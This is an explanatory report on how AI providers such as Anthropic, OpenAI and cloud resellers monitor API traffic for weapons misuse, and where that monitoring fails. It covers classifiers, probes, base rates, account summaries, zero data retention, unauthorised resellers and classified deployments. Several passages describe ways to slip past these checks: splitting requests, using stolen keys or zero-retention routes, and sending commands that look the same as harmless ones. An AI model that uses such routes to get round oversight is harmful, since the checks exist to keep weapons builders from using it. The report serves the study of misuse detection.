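A provider can enforce a ban, or hold customers to an approved purpose, only if it notices violations. People who would rather build the limits into the machine expect providers to miss a lot. In the Pentagon's case, Anthropic could see nothing because it had no access to the prompts. With an ordinary API customer, the provider receives several kinds of evidence and can examine them in several ways, but all the evidence comes from the developer's side of the connection.

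### What arrives with a request

The hobbyist's sprinkler gives an idea of what each kind of evidence is worth.

| Evidence | What the provider could learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Text, including standing instructions | The tomatoes are at 40 degrees | Whether there is a real garden or only a simulation |
| Sound | Her words, and perhaps a motor in the background | Who else is nearby |
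| Pictures, if she sends any | The hose and the flower beds | Anything outside the frame or between frames |
| Tool names and descriptions | The program offers `turn_to` and `water` | What the code behind those names does |
| Account and payment data | Her name, email address, card and rough location | What she has connected |
| Timing | Short bursts of requests on summer evenings | Whether a lamp or a camera is keeping the same hours |

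Text is usually the most useful evidence, since people tend to explain what they are doing to a model they want help from. Account data helps more with companies than with individuals. A request about lifting equipment looks ordinary from a crane firm and slightly odd from a florist, but a private person's card number doesn't show what hardware they are using. Location can mislead, as several of the weapons developers Anthropic caught in 2026 had disguised theirs.

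One account can also carry traffic from thousands of people. A company that sells talking toys may send the traffic from all of them through a single account, so the provider can't easily tell one child from another. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, recommends attaching a stable identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI block one person rather than the whole business. Identifiers are optional, and developers have to supply them again for each API and each live voice session.

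### The same messages from a sprinkler, a camera and a gun

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's own servers. The provider can observe what those tools do, but a tool that drives a motor on somebody's workbench sends back only a result.

Suppose three neighbours build the same motorised mount from the same parts. One attaches a hose, another a camera for photographing birds, and the third a rifle. All three use a program that declares `turn_to`, which takes an angle, and `activate`, which takes a number of seconds. A generic name like "activate" can have an innocent reason, since a hobbyist might want to use the same code for a hose in summer and a lamp in winter. Each program sends the model a spoken direction to interpret, the model returns 40 degrees and two seconds, and the program reports "done".

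If the messages controlling different devices are identical, no classifier can tell the devices apart from those messages, so it will give a rifle the same score as a sprinkler. In such cases, the share of rifles it catches equals the share of sprinklers it wrongly flags, and a stricter setting raises both equally.

Other evidence often shows what the mount is for. The hobbyist mentions tomatoes, the photographer mentions a woodpecker, and the engineer behind the sentry gun talked of being under attack. But someone running a laser-tag arena or filming a home movie may talk the same way, and many people who operate a mount by voice would only call out directions. A picture would help more, though a camera fixed to the mount might show only what the mount is pointing at. The provider can therefore mistake a harmless project for a hostile one, or the reverse.

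A provider can more easily tell what a machine is for while someone is still building it. A finished machine under the model's control generates more messages, but people asking for help with building one tend to explain more. For example, asking why a mount drifts off target after each recoil reveals more about the machine than a month of messages containing only angles would.

### Scoring requests as they arrive

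The fastest form of monitoring is a classifier that scores requests or answers in real time. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers built from versions of Claude. Each looks for one type of violation, and several can run at once during a conversation. If one detects a likely problem, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. People can't do this job because it requires processing trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

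OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into levels of risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. It can also hold back an answer from an individual user while it runs further checks.

OpenAI says it may currently block individual users over suspicious biology or chemistry activity, and it has extra checks for cybersecurity. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the real-time filters on its API covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. The company warned that they would sometimes block legitimate requests. Neither company's system was built to detect motor commands, and a `turn_to` call would not have triggered Anthropic's filters.

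Nuclear weapons suit a classifier better than some other subjects do. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that over a year of tests, the agency developed a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a bomb. Anthropic then used artificial prompts based on this work to train and test a classifier. TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* reports that it was 96% accurate in tests.

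Even with this help, Axios points out, it can be hard to tell a legitimate researcher from somebody who wants a bomb. But the subject at least has its own vocabulary, which few people use by accident. An expert on gun mounts would struggle to write a comparable list for run-time commands, because commands to turn, tip and switch on are common to nearly every machine with a motor. A list for questions about designing a gun mount would be much easier to write.

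### Reading the model's internal activity

A provider can also monitor what happens inside the model. As a model processes a conversation, it calculates long lists of numbers at each step and uses them to choose the next piece of text. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Engineers set the weights by training the probe on conversations labelled harmful or harmless. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses numbers the model has already calculated.

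Anthropic uses a two-stage system, described in its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, in which a probe first screens every exchange. If the probe's score is high, a more powerful classifier examines both the request and the answer, and the system combines the two scores. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report running their classifier system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting 1 December 2025. It ran in the background, so its decisions didn't affect customers. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

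Nobody labelled that month's traffic by hand, so the 500 may include some requests that should have been refused. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged, therefore can't have been much above 0.05%. That is very low, but the system was built to detect requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and nothing suggests that a system built to detect requests about gun mounts would do as well.

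If a model has worked out from several small hints that a mount carries a rifle, a probe may detect that inference in the model's internal activity even when it never appears in the answer. But the model works from the same messages as any other monitor. If a mount with a hose and a mount with a rifle produce identical messages, they also produce identical internal activity, and a probe can't tell them apart.

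### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. For example, a hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 accounts connected to hardware, of which 100 are building weapons. If its classifier catches 95% of the weapons builders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 95 weapons builders and 9,999 other accounts.

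The classifier catches 95 of the 100 weapons builders. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless accounts, which is 9,999. That makes 10,094 flagged accounts, and fewer than one in a hundred of them is building a weapon. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of accounts that are building weapons (here 0.0001), d is the proportion of those that the classifier catches (0.95), and f is the false alarm rate (0.01). A lower false alarm rate changes the result a great deal:

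| Invented false alarm rate | Harmless accounts flagged | Weapons accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

Catching more weapons builders barely helps by comparison. If the classifier caught all 100 and still flagged 1% of harmless accounts, the share of correct flags would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For most flags to be correct, the provider would have to flag fewer than about one in 10,000 harmless accounts.

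The 0.05% row applies to accounts a rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured per request. At that rate, a warehouse cart that sends 2,000 requests a day would trigger one false alarm a day on average. But false alarms probably cluster around certain subjects, so most carts would trigger none while a few triggered many. Either way, a provider can't assume that a low false-alarm rate per request means a low rate per customer.

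Tests of a real product show the same effect at a much higher base rate. *SITO* (2026) reports an outside evaluation of a commercial service that screens text for harm. The service flagged only 1.3% of harmless English messages, even though the researchers had chosen difficult ones. But if 1% of all messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of its flags would be right in the categories of bullying, manipulating people into giving up information or money, and recruiting people to move stolen money. A provider looking for weapons builders would probably face a base rate far below 1%.

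The service made no false alarms in three other categories, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English examples. *SITO* calculates that with so few examples, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.2%, and then only one flag in five would be right. To show that a rate is below 0.01%, a provider would need about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. Engineers might generate that many artificial conversations for a nuclear classifier, but for hardware they would need a realistic collection of everything people attach to motors, which is much harder to produce.

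A classifier can have high accuracy and still flag far more harmless accounts than harmful ones. If the 96% reported for the nuclear classifier meant that it was wrong on 4% of both harmful and harmless cases, it would flag about 40,000 harmless accounts in the invented example to catch 96 weapons builders. The tests did not try to reproduce the mix of real traffic, so the figure gives little idea of how the classifier performs in use.

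Classifiers are still useful. In the first row of the table, an investigator who picked accounts at random would find one weapons builder in 10,000, while one who picked from the flagged accounts would find about one in 106. But a flag isn't proof, and closing all 10,094 flagged accounts would punish 9,999 innocent customers. Reading each account for 15 minutes instead would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person, which a large provider could easily afford. OpenAI tells customers on its page about additional safety checks that a notice from its automated systems doesn't by itself mean they broke the rules.

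A second check can quickly improve the odds. Suppose a reviewer keeps 90% of the 95 weapons builders on the list and 1% of the harmless accounts. The list shrinks to about 186 accounts, nearly half of them building weapons. But the reviewer can do this only with evidence the classifier lacked, because looking again at the same angle and "done" would leave the same uncertainty.

### Looking across an account's history

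A provider can also look for evidence in the rest of the account's activity. Splitting work into many small requests weakens checks that judge each request alone. Anthropic gives this as a reason for storing some customers' traffic long enough to compare requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Anthropic developed one method for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. The difficulty was much like the one with motors. A request to click a button on a website may come from somebody testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the solution:

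1. A model condenses each exchange, which may be as long as a book and include pictures, into a few hundred tokens that cover the user's intent and any effects in the real world.
2. Hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, go to a model that writes a report on the overall pattern, rates how harmful it is and cites the exchanges that support its view.
3. A member of staff reads the worrying reports. If the concern seems justified, they check the cited exchanges and a random sample of others before taking any action.

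Staff compared the summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm was involved. The method also found problems that nobody had specified in advance, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Among users who weren't paid to test the system, the worst behaviour it found was some advertising spam. Sumers and colleagues call the work early research, and few people were using the feature at the time.

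For hardware, the method would work best when at least one conversation reveals the purpose. For example, the sprinkler's owner might ask in May how much water tomatoes need, which would explain a summer of traffic that otherwise contains only angles. If an account contains only angles, the summary of its summaries won't show what they are for.

If an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems flagged as risky, OpenAI may also temporarily run extra checks on everything the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. If a robotics company's security team tests the company's own software, the extra checks could also apply to requests from its robots.

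Large customers can now do part of this work themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff. For a factory, this could be better than review by the provider, since a supervisor can walk over and look at the machine. It doesn't protect against a customer who is building a weapon.

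### What human investigators add

Investigators can use evidence from outside the traffic. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists public information and tips from partners among the ways the company finds misuse, alongside its detection tools and enforcement staff. Its investigators then read the activity, try to work out who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the classifiers. The company also watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, and compares account activity with normal patterns to find unusual spikes.

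For hardware, public information may matter more than traffic spikes. A builder who posts a video shows the machine itself, which the API traffic does not. An investigator who can link the video to an account does not have to infer from the angles in the traffic that the machine is a gun.

Looking for unusual volumes of activity would miss many dangerous customers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*) studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned over cyberattacks, choosing ones with enough detail to map their methods. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and counted how many attack techniques it had used from a standard catalogue. The typical account used 16. A group that ran an espionage campaign against governments scored 100 but used only 30, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It was dangerous because it had set up Claude to carry out a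 long series of steps without help. Guru and colleagues conclude that the riskiest customers often look ordinary if one considers only the type and number of their activities. Traffic from a gun mount that receives a few commands a day would look even more ordinary.

Investigators also can't always tell what a customer intends, even with all the available evidence. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company did not know whether anyone meant to use the results of the proposed chikungunya research as a weapon. He also said it was concerning for a military institution to do that kind of research, The Next Web reports.

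### Six weapons cases and one that looked like paperwork

Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 is the best public evidence of how these methods work together on weapons. In four of its six conventional weapons cases, customers used Claude to develop weapons software or designs. Two of these were the Yemeni rocket programme and the Russian drone swarm. In the third, somebody in China worked on a system to intercept torpedoes, including a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. In the fourth, a Chinese researcher built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and midway through the work changed its standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

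Anthropic says it found all four through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. Its automated safeguards helped by blocking many of the Yemeni cell's requests and flagging material that linked the Chinese researcher to military institutions. But people worked out that the separate pieces belonged to a weapons programme. Anthropic announced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development only afterwards. This order matters for hardware because engineers can train a classifier much more easily once investigators have found real cases.

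The other two cases involved gathering information and buying goods. A customer in China collected public information about microwave weapons that can disable drones, and wrote briefings for senior officials. The other customer described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, and his case is the hardest of the six to recognise from individual requests.

He used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes in English, Chinese and Russian, and draft tender documents. The goods included German instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand solar cell wafers of a type made for spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrew. He said the German instruments were for civilian medical research. Claude also helped run the office, such as by comparing prices for about 40 items per tender. He was also arranging the construction of a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit.

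Any purchasing department sends messages like these, and Anthropic says the case was particularly challenging because each request seemed "individually mundane". The manager's briefings for his director, written in the same account, made the purpose clear. They described the purchases as a way round European trade controls and cited orders from Russian government and defence customers. A colleague who used Claude only to ask for quotes would have left no such evidence. Anthropic banned the account and set up extra monitoring for attempts to open new ones.

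A provider would have difficulty identifying somebody who bought parts for a gun mount or asked for help with each component separately. Requests for a motor controller, a camera bracket or a program that converts speech into angles are all reasonable, and thousands of harmless customers make them. An investigator would need a message that links these requests to a weapon, or some evidence from outside the account.

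All six customers used Claude to write software or documents, and none had a weapon that took commands from Claude while it operated. The cases therefore show that Anthropic can recognise some weapons projects when customers send it long specifications, code and briefings. They are much weaker evidence that a provider could recognise a weapon being controlled at run time, when it may receive only a few spoken words and a number.

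### A study of nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied more generally what people do with tools on the company's API, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. Researchers had Claude read each call in context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and score it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores for each group.

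Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and most of the rest were for office tasks. A few groups of calls involved the physical world. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk, among the highest averages, and 2.9 for autonomy. Responding to fire emergencies scored 3.6 for risk and 5.2 for autonomy. These scores are modest for activities that could kill someone, and Anthropic uses them to compare actions rather than as precise measurements.

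About 80% of the calls came from systems that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. But when staff checked the results, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Human supervision is also the main condition in Anthropic's later rules for physical machines, and even a careful reading of the messages could only estimate whether it was present.

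The company said it could not reliably connect separate API requests into a single session, so it saw each call in isolation. It could connect them for Claude Code, its own programming tool, which gives it a fuller view of somebody writing a robot's software than of the robot running. It could not tell whether an action was real or simulated, and it suspected that many of the riskiest calls were security tests. It also could not see what a customer's own systems did after a call. A call that seemed to move sodium with nobody watching might have gone to a technician for approval or to a simulation.

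The study was also bound to miss rare projects. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so a system that makes thousands of them a day counted for far more than one that makes a few. The company also excluded groups with too few calls or customers. A single gun mount would have been grouped with harmless pan-tilt cameras or placed in a group too small to report.

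## Customers and traffic the provider does not see

Anthropic's investigators found the Yemeni rocket cell and the Moscow purchasing manager by reading messages and linking them to accounts. They could not have done this if another company had held the messages or if nobody had kept them, and it would have been much harder if a dozen strangers had shared each account. All three situations occur, and a better classifier does not fix them.

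### Models bought through a cloud company

A water company that wants Claude to help run its pumps might buy access from a cloud company instead of Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other companies' models, and this is often simpler for a customer that already keeps its data with one of them. The cloud company then does some or all of the monitoring.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells models through Bedrock. It runs them in accounts that belong to its own staff and that the model makers cannot access. Before June 2026 its monitoring was fully automatic, according to an older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Classifiers gave harmful content a category and a confidence level, and no person read it. AWS might share the classifiers' statistics with a model's maker, but never the messages.

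Claude Fable 5 was briefly an exception on Amazon Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the model only if they let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS has since dropped that arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now stores the traffic for up to 30 days, and Anthropic receives none of the content. AWS staff may read messages that a classifier has flagged, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to the model.

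If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the customer to ask about it and may suspend customers who do not answer. AWS therefore has to notice when somebody breaks Anthropic's rules on connecting Claude to a pump. AWS also holds the only records, so if a video appeared of an armed robot that used Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic would need AWS's help to find the account.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and promises that OpenAI will not see customers' prompts or answers. Software looks for repeated signs of abuse, and authorised Microsoft employees can read what it flags. Approved customers can switch off storage and human review, which leaves only automatic checks. By contrast, Microsoft says that Anthropic runs Claude and processes the data, though on Microsoft's computers. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety staff.

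Google's rules depend on the model and on the customer's contract. For most of its own models, Google may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days and let employees read them, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Customers who have signed a separate master agreement are exempt by default. For outside models that Google classes as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it stores every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. Google tells customers that they must agree to share this data with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's software examines the data where Google stores it.

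| Model and seller | Who may read flagged messages | What the model's maker receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock | AWS staff | None of the content |
| OpenAI's models through Microsoft | Microsoft staff, unless the customer has an exemption | None of the content |
| Claude through Microsoft | Anthropic's safety staff | The traffic, because Anthropic runs the model |
| Claude Fable 5 through Google Cloud | Google staff | Data the customer has to agree to share |

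The same suspicious request could therefore reach Anthropic's staff if the water company had bought Claude through Microsoft, but stay within AWS if the company had used Bedrock.

### Requests that nobody keeps

Under zero data retention, a provider processes a request, returns the answer and keeps no copy of either. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a promise to eligible API customers that OpenAI's staff cannot review their content. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

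Classifiers still score each request as it passes through, so OpenAI can block one that is plainly dangerous on its own, but it cannot review past requests. Suppose the neighbour with the rifle mount asks in March why it drifts after each recoil, and from April sends only angles. A provider with records could connect the angles to the earlier question. Without records, the provider's only chance to notice would be in March, because nobody could find the question later if the classifier let it through.

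Anthropic decided that this risk was too great with its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts and answers from what it calls covered models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that the rule was still in force in November, with 30 days as the default minimum, and lists Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, as a covered model. The rule applies on every cloud platform that sells these models. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has opened a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep the data longer. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Anthropic may keep some messages for up to two years.

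The stored messages let Anthropic's software compare requests over time. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), no employee can read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that the software flags. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

The rule does little about hardware because it applies only to covered models, which Anthropic chooses for their ability in fields such as software engineering, science and cybersecurity. Customers with zero data retention can keep it for every other Claude model. An older model outside the rule can turn "tomatoes" into 40 degrees, so a firm with zero data retention could use one to run a voice-controlled gun and leave no transcript with Anthropic. The weapons developers that Anthropic caught in 2026 were also using models outside the rule.

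Zero data retention is available only to organisations that qualify for it. Hobbyists with ordinary accounts and people who use Claude's consumer apps do not have it. The gap therefore mostly concerns established companies and the people who use a model through them.

### Why customers ask not to be logged

Most organisations that want zero data retention have ordinary reasons, and many have promised confidentiality to somebody else. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged advice, a bank's may contain information that could move a share price, and a drug company's may contain reports of side effects. Rules often limit who may see such material, and they exclude reviewers at an AI company. Customers told Anthropic that they did not object to a person checking flagged messages, as long as that person was one of their own employees.

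A company that lets a new supplier store its data may also have to notify all its customers and change its contracts with them. Microsoft, which sells access to Claude, limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 in June while its lawyers studied the retention rule. A consultant on Reddit, quoted by InfoQ, says a large Dutch bank forbids using Claude through Microsoft because of how the data is handled.

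Customers who connect models to machines have further reasons to refuse storage of their messages. A household robot that sends a picture every second may send images of somebody's bedroom. The water company's prompts could describe which valves matter most and what happens when they fail, which would help a saboteur who broke into the provider's records. A water company that refuses storage is therefore no more suspicious than one that accepts it.

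Both providers are trying to get the benefit of records without holding them. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the automated monitoring that sends its flags to the customer's staff, will be able to store the data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Until it is ready, Anthropic allows eligible customers to use the Fable models with zero data retention, but only for their own internal business applications. A factory running its own robots could qualify, but a company that sells robots would need separate terms. AWS says this arrangement ends on Bedrock on 31 December 2026.

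OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August, but its version also notifies OpenAI of a flag, giving the type and severity of the suspected misuse without the content. OpenAI can use this to decide whether to act against the account. This makes it the better design against a customer who is building a weapon, because the alert goes to someone other than the builder.

OpenAI's signal would be hard to act on, though. An employee who saw a severe weapons alert on an account could not read the messages to see whether the customer was arming a drone or writing a thriller. The customer can share the messages to appeal, and an innocent one probably would. When OpenAI announced the system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not yet check whether it worked as described. OpenAI had promised a technical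 paper for September.

### Many people behind one account

A provider that keeps every message may still not know who wrote each one. If a firm runs 5,000 voice-controlled robots through one account and one owner attaches a weapon to their robot, that owner's commands reach the provider mixed with cleaning commands from the other 4,999 owners.

Providers deal with customers they cannot see mostly through contracts. OpenAI requires business customers not to let their end users break its policies, and bars customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts. This leaves some of the policing to the robot maker, which is sensible because the maker knows who bought each robot and may see it when it comes in for repair, but it works only if the maker checks for misuse.

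A provider can miss a lot when the developer is dishonest. For example, Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was using Claude to run more than 20 dating apps, which told users they were meeting real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, and Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible in any single exchange. The instructions read like those for an ordinary role-playing companion. The business was fraudulent because of the apps' advertising and payment systems, just as a motorised mount is dangerous because of what is bolted on top of it.

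### Resellers without permission

Some companies sell access to Claude without Anthropic's agreement, often to people in countries Anthropic does not serve, such as China, Russia and Iran. They open large numbers of accounts under false identities, or use login details stolen from legitimate businesses. The provider may then see every request but attribute it to the wrong customer. If somebody controlled a gun mount using a key stolen from an accountancy firm, the requests for aiming angles would appear to come from that firm.

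In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for chikungunya research, and investigators traced the request to a business of this kind, a research platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Many of the scientists were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform reached Claude through resellers and a zero-retention service.

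Anthropic banned all the accounts it could connect to the platform. It also worked with partners to take down the networks that had relayed the traffic, and notified other AI companies and the authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the platform's developers were using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through partners that kept no data. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

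The banned people regained access because Anthropic could not reliably recognise them when they returned. Its investigators still kept track of the platform for weeks after the ban.

Shared accounts weaken methods that rely on an account's history, as another case shows. A reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the application was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help to strengthen one. An automated summary of the account would have mixed this work with that of the other customers, so an investigator could not have used the earlier messages to judge the applicant's intent.

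Some people use a provider's model without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had passed its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One of those customers, whom Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance and thought that Kimi was doing the work. Anthropic could read the request but had no agreement with the person who wrote it, who could not have consulted Anthropic's rules. A robot builder using Kimi in the same period could unknowingly have been running the robot on Claude.

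Using a reseller is also a poor way to keep a project secret. Anthropic says resellers often save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies as training data, so a builder who uses one to avoid Anthropic's attention may be giving the project to someone less careful with it.

### Rules for intermediaries

OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries lets it question such services before they open. For example, it could ask who a service's customers are and whether the service can identify one of them after a complaint. Robot makers are exempt, so the rule does not help OpenAI learn who owns the 5,000 robots.

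Anthropic forbids customers to resell Claude or pass on access by unauthorised means. They also may not give access to anyone Anthropic has banned or to people in countries it does not serve. It can close an account for breaking these rules, as it can for a false declaration on an access form, without proving what the customer was building.

An honest cloud company will follow such rules, but a reseller that pays with stolen cards is already breaking the law and is unlikely to follow them. Anthropic therefore looks for irregular patterns in account data, tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation so it can ban them together, and can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale. For biology, it has concluded that these measures are not enough and that providers need both evidence of who a customer is and some stored data. The same reasoning would apply to machines, but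 Anthropic currently requires neither when a customer connects a model to a motor.

### Classified networks

On a classified government network, the customer controls the computers and decides what leaves them. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on such networks in the United States, according to Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic later told the federal appeals court in Washington that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot see how it is used, has no technical means to control it and has no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026).

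OpenAI, by contrast, says in its public statement on its Pentagon agreement that running its models only in the cloud, behind its own classifiers, lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. It also says that employees with security clearance will stay "in the loop", which could mean anything from reading prompts to being on call.

| | Anthropic, in its court filings | OpenAI, in its public statement |
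|---|---|---|
| See how the military uses the model | No | Enough to check that its limits hold |
| Change it | Only by supplying a new version, which the Pentagon can test first | Yes, by updating its classifiers |
| Switch it off | No | Not stated directly, though a company that runs the safety systems could presumably block requests |

Both companies had an interest in the accounts they gave. Anthropic benefited from showing that it had no control, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage military operations. OpenAI was defending its deal to critics who feared that it had given the Pentagon a free hand, so it wanted to show that it had kept some control. Anthropic's account has better support, because the judge in California accepted that it cannot reach a model after delivery. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account without the full contract and some knowledge of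 how the system runs. If that account is accurate, the Pentagon's fear that a vendor might interfere during a mission applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

OpenAI presents the cloud-only arrangement as protection against autonomous weapons because it keeps the model off "edge devices", the computers on the drone or vehicle itself. This prevents a drone from carrying an OpenAI model and using it to choose its own targets, but a model in the cloud could still help plan a strike by drones running other software. OpenAI's classifiers could check the planning messages, but they would receive none from the drones.

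## Whether cutting off access stops a dangerous project

A provider's main sanction against a dangerous project is to close the account. When OpenAI closed the account of the engineer who built the sentry gun, the mount lost its speech link. The motors, the rifle and the engineer's own software did not depend on OpenAI, so the dangerous part of the project still worked.

A ban still works best against run-time control, and it takes effect faster than any inspector or court could act. How much the builder loses depends on what the model was doing. A robot that relied on Claude to look round a cluttered room and decide what to pick up would do very little without it. The sentry gun's model very probably only turned spoken directions into angles, and a joystick can do that job.

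A ban does not affect software that the model has already written, or a model that runs on the device itself. Someone building a device that runs its own model may still lose access to a hosted model they were using for the rest of the software.

### A rocket, a drone swarm and a surveillance system

The September 2026 report from Anthropic describes three projects whose software could outlast the ban. The first belongs to the weapons cell in northern Yemen. Its members ran several copies of Claude Code at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They then fired their guided rocket in a test that appears to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude why.

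Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the cell ever put a working weapon into service. But the cell had already built an offline flight-simulation toolkit that runs without Claude or commercial engineering software such as MATLAB.

The ban probably still set the cell back. Its rocket had just failed, so it had to find the fault and correct the code, and it had been using Claude in place of software engineers. The toolkit can test a correction, but the cell's members have to come up with it. However, Anthropic says that the weapons developers it caught already had expertise in the hardware they were working on, so the cell lost labour more than knowledge. Nobody outside the cell can say how much longer the rocket will now take, and Anthropic says it has only a limited view of the wider programme.

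The Russian freelancers building a swarm of attack drones began in mid-May 2026. Anthropic's report covers cases up to August, so they had at most about three and a half months with Claude. In that time they tested software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Claude Code saved its work directly into the team's project files, so the team kept it after the ban.

The design for these drones called for a small onboard language model, not Claude, to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. The model could select targets, including people, and give the command to detonate without anyone's approval. A finished drone would send nothing to Anthropic, and would keep working even if Anthropic closed every Claude account.

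A project with a design still has to build a working weapon, and fitting a language model into a drone is harder than it sounds. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) examines a civilian version of the problem. It tests small models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions, such as what a search-and-rescue drone should do in a strengthening crosswind with a 30% battery reserve. The best small model answered 77.65% correctly, close to the 80.15% scored by GPT-5 Chat, a large hosted model.

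Getting the small models to run on a robotics board was the difficult part. Michelson and colleagues tried four models built specially for choosing among options. Three never answered a question on the board, and the fourth ran but failed to reproduce its original probabilities. Ordinary small language models did work there, taking roughly 4 to 17 seconds a question. A team that loses access to Claude at this stage loses its help just as the awkward faults begin to appear, so the ban may have set the freelancers back more than their saved files suggest.

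The third project, a surveillance system rather than a weapon, is the clearest example of the limits of a ban. A subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude as the main engineer on Lakana 360, which was built for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. It runs on the customer's premises with local models. Anthropic banned the subscriber, which interrupted further design work, but acknowledges that the ban did not affect the system already in place.

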